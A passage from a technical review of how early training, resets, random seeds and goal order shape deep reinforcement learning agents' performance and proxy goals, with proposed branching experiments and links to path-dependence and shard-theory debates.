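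AltNet also works without a replay buffer, because its passive network can learn from each new batch of the active network's experience. Maheshwari and colleagues tested this with PPO on a simulated four-legged robot over ten million steps. Ordinary PPO's return rose to a moderate level and then declined. With standard resets, performance collapsed after every reset. AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's return and stayed there. A single task is weak evidence about on-policy agents in general, but the result shows that damage to the network can limit an agent that discards its old data.

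### Giving early experience less weight

Kang and colleagues argue that resets alone cannot cure the primacy bias, because the agent still draws its early records more often than later ones. The "forget" half of Forget and Grow therefore makes records less likely to be drawn as they age. At step t, the record from step i has the weight

w = max(τ, (1 − ε)^(t − i))

and its chance of being drawn is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The minimum, τ, keeps old records from disappearing altogether. In the full algorithm, ε is 0.00001 and τ is 0.1, so a record's weight halves in about 69,000 steps and reaches the minimum after about 230,000.

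By this formula, the newest tenth of a million-record buffer receives about 38% of the draws and the oldest tenth about 6%, compared with 10% each under uniform sampling. The formula changes a record's total draws less, because early records get most of their draws while the buffer is nearly empty. Over a million steps with 256 draws per step, the thousandth record gets about 1,320 draws, compared with 1,770 under uniform sampling, and the 500,000th gets about 230, compared with 180.

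Kang and colleagues also overlook that a full reset stops earlier draws from affecting the network's weights. After a full reset at step 800,000, uniform sampling gives every record already in the buffer the same expected number of draws, whether the agent collected it at step 1,000 or step 500,000. Only records collected after the reset get fewer. Giving old records less weight probably helps for another reason: recent records come from better policies and are more relevant to what the agent does now.

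On a humanoid walking task, a SAC agent with resets, ageing records and a growing critic scored 53% higher than one with resets alone, and on a two-legged runner it scored 27% higher. But the growing critic ended up with seven layers instead of three, so these figures do not isolate the effect of ageing. The full algorithm usually beat its competitors across 41 tasks, with three seeds each. When the researchers changed only the sampling method, ageing worked best. Prioritised replay, which favours records that the critic predicts badly, also improved on uniform sampling by a wide margin. It does not specifically favour recent records, so some of the benefit of ageing may come simply from choosing more useful data.

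### Networks that may not need resets

A network that stays trainable would not need resets. Hussing and colleagues moved towards this by normalising their critics, which kept the value estimates from diverging. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two network designs, Simba and its more heavily normalised successor SimbaV2, on hard control tasks. Without resets, Simba stopped benefiting from a higher replay ratio beyond one or two updates per step, depending on the set of tasks, but resets allowed it to improve further. SimbaV2 kept improving as the replay ratio rose, and resets made it slightly worse because it lost time recovering from them. A version with SimbaV2's other changes but without its normalisation did not benefit from higher replay ratios.

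These results suggest that resets treat a problem that better network design can prevent, at least in control tasks. The evidence from other recent work is less clear. Under observation noise, Bordne and Biedenkapp's agents did better with resets alone than with resets and layer normalisation, though layer normalisation is simpler than SimbaV2's normalisation. For Atari, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still lists resets among the techniques that made BBF's large network effective.

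Normalisation may also fail to repair a network that is already damaged. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives the example of cloned units, which have identical incoming and outgoing weights. They produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so ordinary training never separates them. Adding normalisation doesn't separate them either, because it treats both in the same way, but giving them new random weights would.

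### What a reset leaves in place

A reset interrupts the network loop directly by removing the weights that early training produced. It affects the data loop only indirectly, because the buffer still contains the data that earlier policies collected, and the new network learns from that data before it has collected much of its own.

The new network can still improve the data. If it learns a better policy from the buffer, it collects better experience, which improves the policy further. Nikishin and colleagues call this a virtuous circle. A newly reset agent also behaves almost randomly for a short time and may reach states that the old policy avoided. But this phase is only a small part of training, and it doesn't occur in AltNet, which avoids the collapse in performance after a reset.

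The replay buffer could carry a preference for one of two equally good targets across a reset. Suppose the stored data contains four attempts at A for every attempt at B, and replaying an attempt gives as much practice as making one. In the earlier model of practice, with h = 0.2, a new network trained on this data for ten time steps would succeed 80% of the time at A and 33% at B. It would then get a higher expected return from A, even if it started with no preference. After fifty time steps, the rates would be nearly 100% and 86%, so training the new network for longer before it acts should weaken the inherited preference.

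Removing old records does not necessarily break this chain. DrQ keeps only its latest 100,000 records and resets every 200,000 steps, so at each reset its buffer holds only data collected since the previous reset. Each new network still learns from the choices of the one before it, which learned from its own predecessor's. Ageing the records, as Kang and colleagues do, reduces the influence of early choices but increases that of recent ones, which may reflect the same preference.

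When colour and shape always belong to the same object, the stored data do not favour either. A fully reset network would then settle on colour or shape again, depending on its new weights and any bias in the training method. Resetting only the last layer, as in SPR, would keep the earlier layers, which may already detect colour better than shape. The effect of distillation is harder to predict. In mazes where the two features coincide, an agent that follows colour behaves much like one that follows shape, so a new network trained to imitate it might learn either.

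The reset experiments do not test these predictions. Nikishin et al., Schwarzer et al., Kang et al. and Maheshwari et al. all judged their agents by reward or game score. These measures cannot show which of two equally rewarding correlates an agent pursues. A suitable test would be to train many off-policy maze agents, reset some, and compare their choices in mazes that separate colour from shape. The test would need to include agents with an unusual preference, because a common preference would probably return after a reset anyway.

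## Experiments that separate early data from other sources of chance

Runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds often end with very different scores. Early experience is only one possible cause, because the seed fixes the first random actions along with the initial weights, all later exploration noise, the order of replayed records and any randomness in the environment. The spread of scores across seeds shows that chance matters, but we can't tell from it which chance event mattered or when it happened.

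*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares these sources of chance to nature (how an agent is initialised) and nurture (the stream of data it meets during its life). To find out whether the earliest data decide the outcome, researchers have to hold some sources fixed while varying others. But many studies neglect the variation between runs on a single task altogether, according to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

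### Pairs of runs with the same start

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied DrQ-v2, a later relative of the DrQ agent that Nikishin and colleagues used. They trained 40 agents on each of the five control tasks where DrQ-v2's results varied most in proportion to their average. On one task, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, several agents had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those did not improve in the next 500 either. The other agents reached fairly similar scores.

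This looks like early lock-in, so the researchers tested whether the start of training was responsible. For each task they created ten starts, each with its own initial weights and some first experience collected with random actions. They then trained two agents from each start, using different random numbers for everything that followed. If the start decided the outcome, the two agents in a pair should have done well or badly together. The correlation between their scores was very small on all five tasks and fluctuated around zero during training.

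The correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the start:

correlation ≈ variance between starts / total variance

If the start accounted for 40% of the variance, the paired scores would have a correlation of about 0.4. Ten pairs are too few to estimate this correlation precisely. By a rough calculation, even with no true effect, the correlation on one task would typically differ from zero by about 0.33, and the average over five tasks by about 0.15. The experiment is good evidence that the start doesn't decide most of the outcome, but the start could still account for 10% or 20% of the variance.

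The first experience was also very short. According to the paper's settings, it was 4,000 frames of random play out of a million frames of training. An accident in the fifth episode would count as later randomness in this experiment, though most people would still call it early.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Bjorck and colleagues also looked for other causes. When they replaced more and more of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its return declined gradually, so the tasks do not seem to require a precise policy that an agent could find only by luck. Starting agents with the image-processing layers of a successful run lowered the average standard deviation across the five tasks only from 181 to 174.

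The failed walking agents had a different problem. Each action is a number between −1 and 1, which the network produces by passing its raw output x through the function tanh(x). The gradient that reaches the rest of the policy network is proportional to

1 − tanh²(x)

This factor is 0.75 at an action of 0.5, but only 0.002 at 0.999. In failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the policy received almost no gradient and hardly changed. Successful runs seemed to begin in the same condition but escaped it.

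A lack of useful data is unlikely to have caused the failure. The agents received some reward from the beginning, and they kept trying different actions because the algorithm adds exploration noise after applying tanh. The failure is better described as a feedback loop in the network, in which large outputs block the gradients that could have made them smaller. Chance probably affects when an agent escapes this loop, but the paired runs suggest that neither the initial weights nor the first few episodes determines that timing.

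To keep the outputs small, the researchers divided the features in the last hidden layer by their length, much as Hussing and colleagues later did with their critics. When they made this change in both the policy and the critic, the standard deviation on the walking task fell from 350 to 7. They then combined the change with a small penalty on large raw outputs and some extra training of the image features during the first 10,000 steps. In 40 runs on each of the five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82, and the average return rose from 405 to 594.

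Across a wider set of 21 tasks, the combination cut the average standard deviation by more than half. Much of the remaining variation came from tasks with sparse rewards. On these tasks, the agent trained two critics on the lower of their two estimates, so a critic that predicted zero nearly everywhere could lower the other's predictions too. Nikishin and colleagues suspected that their critic had similarly settled on zero. Averaging the two estimates in the critics' targets and continuing the extra feature training throughout the run brought the total reduction to more than a factor of three.

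These results show that much of the variation between seeds can come from a fault in the network's design. However, they come from only one type of agent, whose policy passes through a tanh function. The maze agents choose among four moves and have no tanh at their output, so they could not fail in exactly this way.

### Varying one source of chance at a time

Another approach is to fix every source of chance and then let one vary at a time. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) did this in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a deep Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action, on the Atari game Breakout. They trained six groups of five networks for 20 million steps and tested each network on 100 episodes. In one group nothing varied, and all five networks learned identically. In each of the other groups, a single source of chance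 differed between runs.

| What varied | Average final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Order of replayed records | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

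Initial weights appear to matter most, but five runs are too few to rank the sources. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 28 to 136 for initial weights and from about 13 to 62 for exploratory actions. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these two groups. They found a significant difference between initial weights and rounding, but at the lenient 10% level. The ranking also depends on which score they use. When they took each network's best score during training instead of its last, the group with different replay orders had the largest standard deviation, 33, because of a single unusually good network. The game-randomness group is even harder to compare because its agents played a different version of Breakout that sometimes ignored their chosen action.

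The group with different exploratory actions comes closest to testing the effect of early experience, since its agents began with the same weights and collected different data almost immediately. But their random actions continued to differ for the rest of training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of early actions from that of later ones. The agents with different initial weights took the same random actions at first and shared many early experiences, but their final scores still differed widely.

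The rounding result is the most surprising. Graphics processors can add numbers in varying orders, which changes the last digits of the sum. The agents in this group had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until one chose a different action. Its data then changed, and the runs drifted apart. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. In all five groups where something varied, the spread in scores grew during training.

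These results are compatible with those of Bjorck and colleagues, who found that initial weights hardly mattered, because the two experiments measured different things. Nagarajan and colleagues measured whether changing the weights changes the result, while Bjorck and colleagues measured whether keeping the weights the same makes results alike. In a process that amplifies small differences, the first can be true without the second, because changing almost anything leads to a different outcome and no single starting condition predicts what it will be.

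The numbers in the table therefore aren't shares of a total. Supervised learning shows a similar pattern, even though it has no data loop. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports experiments that varied the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to training examples. After one pass through the data, varying one of these produced 25–40% less variation than varying all three. After 32 passes or more, varying any one produced about as much variation as varying all three. The cascade in Breakout is therefore not proof of a data loop, though changes in an agent's own data give small differences another way to grow.

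### Learning from another agent's data

In Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments on Atari, the active and passive agents learned from the same data, but only the active agent's actions generated it. The researchers modelled this design on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed normal vision.

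Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations for why the passive network usually failed. Extra updates on the same data made it worse, so too little training was not the cause. They then gave it the same training targets as the active network, so that errors in its own value estimates could not feed back into its targets, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive one did better relative to it, which suggests that the data had contained too few examples of unusual actions. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, since it does not introduce actions that the agent would otherwise avoid.

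In the most informative test of the data loop, both agents played and filled their own replay buffers, but the "passive" agent trained on a mixture of the two buffers. When 10–20% of the mixture was its own data, the gap between the agents shrank substantially, and with an equal mixture the gap disappeared. Even a modest amount of the agent's own experience was enough to expose errors in its network's estimates.

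The data loop can therefore remove accidental differences between networks as well as amplify them. The passive and active networks started with different weights, and after 100 million steps on identical data they still preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations in the buffer, on average across 57 games. An agent that acts on a mistaken preference sees the resulting rewards and can correct the preference, which can remove differences left over from the initial weights. This may be one reason why the paired runs of Bjorck and colleagues showed so little trace of their shared starts.

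This correction works only on preferences that reduce reward. Ostrovski and colleagues measured only game scores, so their results cannot show whether a preference between equally rewarding targets would persist.

### Later accidents and equal scores

Together, the experiments count against a strong version of early lock-in, in which an agent's first random experience determines its eventual performance. They are much weaker evidence against lock-in that happens a little later, because the walking agents that failed started doing badly early and mostly did not recover, even though their failure was not settled at the very start.

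An accident in another project gives a rough idea of how this can change during training. In *Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers repeated runs with the same seeds. They had neither seeded nor saved the stream of random numbers that simulated quantum measurements, so resumed runs could take a different course. In four of the pairs of original and repeated runs, the histories were identical for about two million steps and then diverged.

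| Seed | Last identical step | Final score, first run | Final score, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 million | 4,453 | 4,675 |
| 1 | 2.15 million | 4,326 | 4,839 |
| 2 | 2.10 million | 901 | 958 |
| 3 | 1.92 million | 270 | 242 |

The seeds differ greatly, but each repeat ended within 12% of the original, so these agents' outcomes seem to have been largely settled by two million steps. The paper warns against treating the repeats as a controlled experiment, and two million steps is hardly early. Still, the contrast with the near-zero correlations that Bjorck and colleagues found suggests that the important question is when a run's outcome becomes predictable.

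All of these experiments measured return or game score, but agents with the same score can behave differently in ways that don't affect the reward. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found a clear case when they trained a small language model to solve arithmetic puzzles. The reward depended on whether the answer was right, but not on whether the model admitted failure when it was wrong. Across 20 training runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

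They also saved the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in how the model generated its later answers. The final rates of admitting failure ranged from 11% to 88%, while the share of puzzles solved varied much less. This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The median standard deviation was 10 percentage points, so the first half of training may have settled more of the outcome in a typical test than it did in this one.

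This is evidence that chance late in training can determine an unrewarded behaviour. But admitting failure is not a proxy goal, and the language model started with habits from earlier training, whereas a maze agent starts with random weights. Researchers would need to apply the same method to agents that could learn to pursue any of several correlates of reward to find out when a proxy goal becomes fixed.

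### A branching test for proxy goals

Such a test could use maze agents that get the same reward for reaching either of two targets, such as a yellow gem in one room and a red line in another. The researchers would train perhaps 20 parent agents with different seeds and save each one after, for example, 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of training. They would then continue training from each saved point four times, with new random numbers each time. At the end they would measure how often each agent chose the gem.

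A preference that is already fixed at time t will be much the same in all the branches from one parent. The degree of lock-in at that time is

L(t) = V_parents / (V_parents + V_branches)

where V_parents is the variance in final preference between parents, after averaging out their branches, and V_branches is the variance among branches of the same parent. L is 0 if the saved state says nothing about the final preference and 1 if it determines it. The correlation that Bjorck and colleagues measured is in effect one point on this curve, for return and very near the start. Early lock-in predicts that L rises steeply in the first few percent of training. If small differences keep cascading, L will stay low until much later.

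The saved state must include everything that affects training, including the optimiser's running averages and the states of the random number generators and the mazes. Researchers can check this by continuing a run twice from the saved state with the same random numbers, which should give identical weights. The quantum experiment shows how easily researchers can miss a stream of random numbers.

The choice of final measurement also affects how many runs an experiment needs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 60 agents in a small grid world and tested each of them several times to separate real differences from evaluation noise. About 11 pairs of runs would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in final success between the study's two types of agent. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would need 93 pairs, because 76% of the variation in that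 verdict was noise. Repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. A branching test should therefore record how often an agent picks each target over many mazes, instead of labelling it a gem agent or a line agent. It should also subtract the evaluation noise from V_branches, because otherwise lock-in will look weaker than it is.

The design above requires 400 continuations. Reveron-Fonseca's runs each took five or six minutes on a laptop. At that speed, the whole test would take less than two days. Agents that learn from images would take longer.

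Branching can show when a preference becomes fixed, but not whether the data or the weights keep it in place. Researchers could test this by swapping replay buffers between off-policy agents. Suppose agent A prefers the gem and agent B the line. One branch would continue with A's network and B's buffer, another with B's network and A's buffer, and two more with the original pairings. Researchers would also train a fresh network on each buffer, as in the data swap of Nikishin and colleagues. If the final preference matches that of the agent that supplied the buffer, the data maintained it. If it matches that of the agent that supplied the network, the cause is in the weights, but it could be either a learned preference or a loss of plasticity. Distinguishing these would require a separate test of how well the network fits new targets.

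Every branch should be free to act after the swap, since the tandem experiments show how badly networks can learn when they can't test what they've learned by acting on it. But A's network will soon fill B's buffer with its own choices. Measuring preferences at several times after the swap would show whether the borrowed data had any effect before A's own choices replaced it. Swapping buffers between two agents with the same preference would show how much disruption the swap itself causes.

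The researchers should then repeat the test in mazes where the yellow object is always the line, so swapping buffers should make little difference. If preferences become fixed just as early as in the mazes with two targets, the data loop is probably not the main reason.

Random seeds may not produce strong enough early preferences to test the loop, so some parents should start with a deliberate bias. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, show why the size of the bias could matter. In their model, a small network cannot represent everything it needs for two options, so it fits the one the agent chooses more often and performs worse on the other. If p is the probability of choosing the option that is better for a network fitted to it, the preference changes at the rate

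p′ = p(1 − p)(δ − D(p))

Here δ is the better option's advantage in basic reward, and D(p) is the extra error the network makes on that option when fitted to the agent's current behaviour. With δ = 0.5, the tipping point is about p = 0.44. An agent that starts at 0.50 ends up always choosing the better option, while one that starts at 0.40 ends up always choosing the worse one. The model assumes the network always fits its current data perfectly, but when Shi and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO from different initial action preferences, the agents' final policies also differed.

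In a task like this, a branching test should find that branches from the same parent agree when the parent is far from the tipping point and split between the two options when it is close. Averaging over all parents would hide this difference, so the researchers should also compare the spread of branches at each starting preference.

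## Which proxy goal an agent learns, by random seed and by training order

Existing experiments on proxy goals vary either the random seed or the order of the tasks, then compare agents at the end of training. They build on a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line were tested with a red line and a yellow gem instead. Agents trained with several seeds generally went to the gem, which suggested that the cause was a bias towards colour rather than chance.

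Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this test was weaker than it seemed. The program shrinks each picture of the maze before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so an agent that went to the gem may often have had no red line in its image. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

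They therefore drew new objects in pure colours, fixed the size of the maze and removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes also cut the training time for each agent from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

### Red channel or green channel

The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Each trained for 10 million steps, and only the random seed differed. The researchers then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which of two objects it reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of mazes, so they counted reaching the same object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

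Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became worse at finding either object.

The explanation is that the agent receives its image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels and an agent can learn to find it from either. On a black background, a red line appears only in the red channel and a green line only in the green one, while a yellow gem appears in both.

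An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. To an observer, this looks like a preference for yellow things over line-shaped things. An agent that relies on the red channel misses a green line in the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this reliance on one colour channel accounts for most of the apparent conflict between colour and shape. But a green-channel agent can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, so something else, perhaps shape, must explain why it chooses the line.

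The backgrounds may explain why so few agents chose the red line. Their textures are spread unevenly across the three color channels, which can make a line easier to find in one channel than in another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse in this test, but those that preferred the green line did not.

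If the choice of channel explains the behaviour, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, but the fit was looser than the researchers had expected, with the first preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned both features and given shape more weight than colour.

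Another result remains unexplained. A further 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the target appeared in only one channel. They should therefore all have made the same choice when the researchers offered them a yellow line and a red gem, yet about half went to each. The yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red channel, but it also appears in the green channel, where the agents had never seen a target. Their responses to that extra signal may depend on weights that training did little to constrain, though nobody has tested this.

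### Rare preferences

The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, which gives an agent more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, and looked for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another had no colour preference. One did worse than a random agent when both lines appeared in a single channel, though it strongly favoured purple lines.

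With 1,000 mazes per pair, sampling error in a preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the strong preferences. How often such agents occur is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers were also looking for anything odd across 11 tests, and such a search will nearly always find some agent that stands out.

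Even so, the results are a reason not to generalise from a single training run. A preference that a researcher explains in detail may have arisen by chance in that run, and an agent retrained with another seed could behave differently for a different reason.

### What the seed changed

Because the seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, the researchers can't tell which of the two produced a given preference. They could find out by training one agent on each combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten sets of mazes, which would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor at 40 minutes per agent. If agents with the same initial weights shared a preference whatever their mazes, the weights would be responsible. If neither the weights nor the mazes predicted the preference, it would depend on how the two combined or on chance later in training. The near-zero correlation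 between Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs doesn't answer this question, because it concerned return, which these preferences didn't affect during training.

The differences between agents are not evidence of the data loop, because colour and shape always belonged to the same object in training. Supervised learning can produce the same pattern. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work in which networks retrained with a new seed did equally well on the usual tests but behaved differently on unfamiliar data.

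They also measured preferences only after training, so it's unclear whether an agent settled on a channel in its first thousand steps or drifted between channels for most of the run.

### Training on one goal after another

Brown and Young studied the influence of early learning more directly by controlling what agents learned first. They trained agents on one goal, or on two goals in succession, and then measured what the agents pursued when offered a choice.

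The mazes were 8-by-8 grids with new walls in every episode. The goal was an object with one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. They trained with PPO for 3 million steps per stage. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object in the maze that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298 agents.

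In the tests, each maze contained two objects. The objects, which included one new colour and two new shapes, formed 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. To check whether the choices were consistent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In nearly 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

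An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the most influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, colour channels explained much of the behaviour, so deep reinforcement learning agents don't seem to have a general preference for colour or for shape, and which feature prevails depends partly on the pictures.

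Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly but gained much less interest in crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore considerably change the agent's final preferences. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

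### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. In its simplest form, each number is the value the agent places on one feature, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability that the agent reaches the object when nothing else is in the maze is

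p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

To simulate training, the model raises the values of the goal's features by small steps, each proportional to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p)

The constant τ comes from an entropy bonus, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is 0.70, so learning in the model stops at a probability of about 81%, which corresponds to agents that are moderately good at reaching their goals. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The full model has 57 fitted constants, shared by all 298 agents.

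A simplified calculation, not from the paper, shows where the effects of history come from. It assumes all features start at zero and are learned equally fast, and it expresses their values as fractions of the level at which learning stops.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
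| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because the second stage never updates them. In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.50 when it meets the red cross. Red and cross share the missing half of the required value equally, so cross ends up at 0.25 instead of 0.50. Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young based their model partly on a 1972 theory of such conditioning.

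To see how much history matters, the researchers compared the model with versions that ignored the order of the goals or used only the last goal. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for perfect predictions. For the last column, they fitted the model to single-stage agents and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents.

| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from single-stage ones |
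|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up feature values could score better than 0.125 on the full set of agents. The full model covers 89% of the distance from the score of equal probabilities to that limit, compared with 88% for the version without order and 67% for the version with only the last goal. Knowing an agent's earlier goals therefore improves predictions a lot, while knowing the order adds little on average. One reason is that order matters mainly when two goals share exactly one feature, as they do for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors.

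The full model also correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 79% of cases, leaving out near-ties and episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The version that used only the last goal was right in 72%. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its mismatch was almost the same on agents left out of the fitting (0.153).

This is good evidence that an agent's training history affects its later goals. It provides little evidence about the effects of accidents in training, because the researchers chose the first goal and trained on it for half of the run. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they couldn't measure how much agents with the same history differ. Some of the model's remaining error may come from these differences.

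### Exploration or representation

An early goal could influence later learning by changing where the agent goes or what the network already responds to. Brown and Young did not separate these explanations, but their design makes the first unlikely in the simpler sequences. The second-stage mazes contained a single object and no blue diamonds, so an agent that still valued blue diamonds could not seek them out and gain more experience of them.

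The first stage could still affect the second-stage data in another way. Most agents did worse for a short time when the goal changed, but in some sequences this drop didn't occur because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. Such an agent reached the new goal often from the start, so its second-stage data contained more successes than the data from an agent that had to relearn.

Blocking is a simpler explanation of why the agent then learned little about the goal's other feature. In that account, the familiar feature left little error to learn from. The prediction model supports this explanation because it reproduces the agents' preferences fairly well without simulating movement or exploration. But the researchers fitted the model's constants to the agents' behaviour, so the constants could reflect some effects of exploration.

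Brown and Young note that persistence and blocking are consistent with plasticity loss. But a general loss of plasticity would not easily explain them on its own. It should make every new feature harder to learn, yet the agents had much less trouble valuing the second goal's features when none of them was already familiar.

### Path dependence and shard theory

These experiments bear on an older argument among alignment researchers about whether an AI system's goals depend on the course of its training. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe two extremes. With maximal path dependence, the outcome depends on what a network learns early, which varies between runs and persists through all later training. With minimal path dependence, every run produces much the same result, and late training often replaces what the network learned earlier.

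With high path dependence, developers could test a half-trained model and trust that the results would hold at the end of training, and an early intervention could have a lasting effect. But two laboratories that used almost the same recipe might produce systems with different goals. Hebbar and Hubinger broke the idea into separate questions that experiments could answer, without taking a side.

In the maze experiments with small agents, changing the random seed could change which feature an agent pursued. The resulting preferences didn't fall into two clean groups, since many agents relied on both the red and the green channel. Early training on a chosen goal could also change an agent's final preferences. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether one could pause a reinforcement learning run and predict which proxy the agent will end up with, but neither experiment tested that.

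Training can also be sensitive to intervention without being sensitive to chance, as the discussion below their post shows. One commenter trained a small network with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network reached a different solution from one trained without the penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 more steps. Another commenter objected that the path doesn't matter in practice if nearly all ordinary runs end in the same place. Brown and Young's results concern sensitivity to intervention, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's concern sensitivity to chance.

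A third commenter expected the main safety-relevant source of path dependence to be the data loop, in which a model influences its own training data. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how this loop might entrench a goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, defines a person's values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards formed and particular situations activate. For example, if someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke.

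Applied to an artificial agent, the argument has several steps:

1. Reward strengthens whatever tendencies were active just before it.
2. Those tendencies then influence behaviour more often in similar situations.
3. Because they are already active when the next reward arrives, they get credit for it too.
4. They also steer the agent towards some experiences and away from others, so rival tendencies have fewer chances of being rewarded.

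For example, a person who values health may avoid the sweet shop and so never strengthen the habit of buying sweets. Turner has suggested using this process deliberately. A developer would first train an AI to seek diamonds, then train it on other tasks that each end with a diamond, so that the original tendency is always active and keeps being reinforced.

Brown and Young's results provide some support for the third step. Agents that learned about a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, much as expected under the diamond plan, and learned less about the new feature. Neither maze experiment tested the fourth step, the data loop, because neither let an agent choose between equally rewarding objects during training.

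Some proponents of shard theory also claim that an agent's values depend relatively little on the design of its network. The maze results give some reason to doubt this. The preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents depended on how the image encodes colour, and Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape in their results to a known bias of convolutional networks, the kind they used. A direct test would be to train different kinds of network on the same sequence of goals.

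### Simplicity and reward pressure

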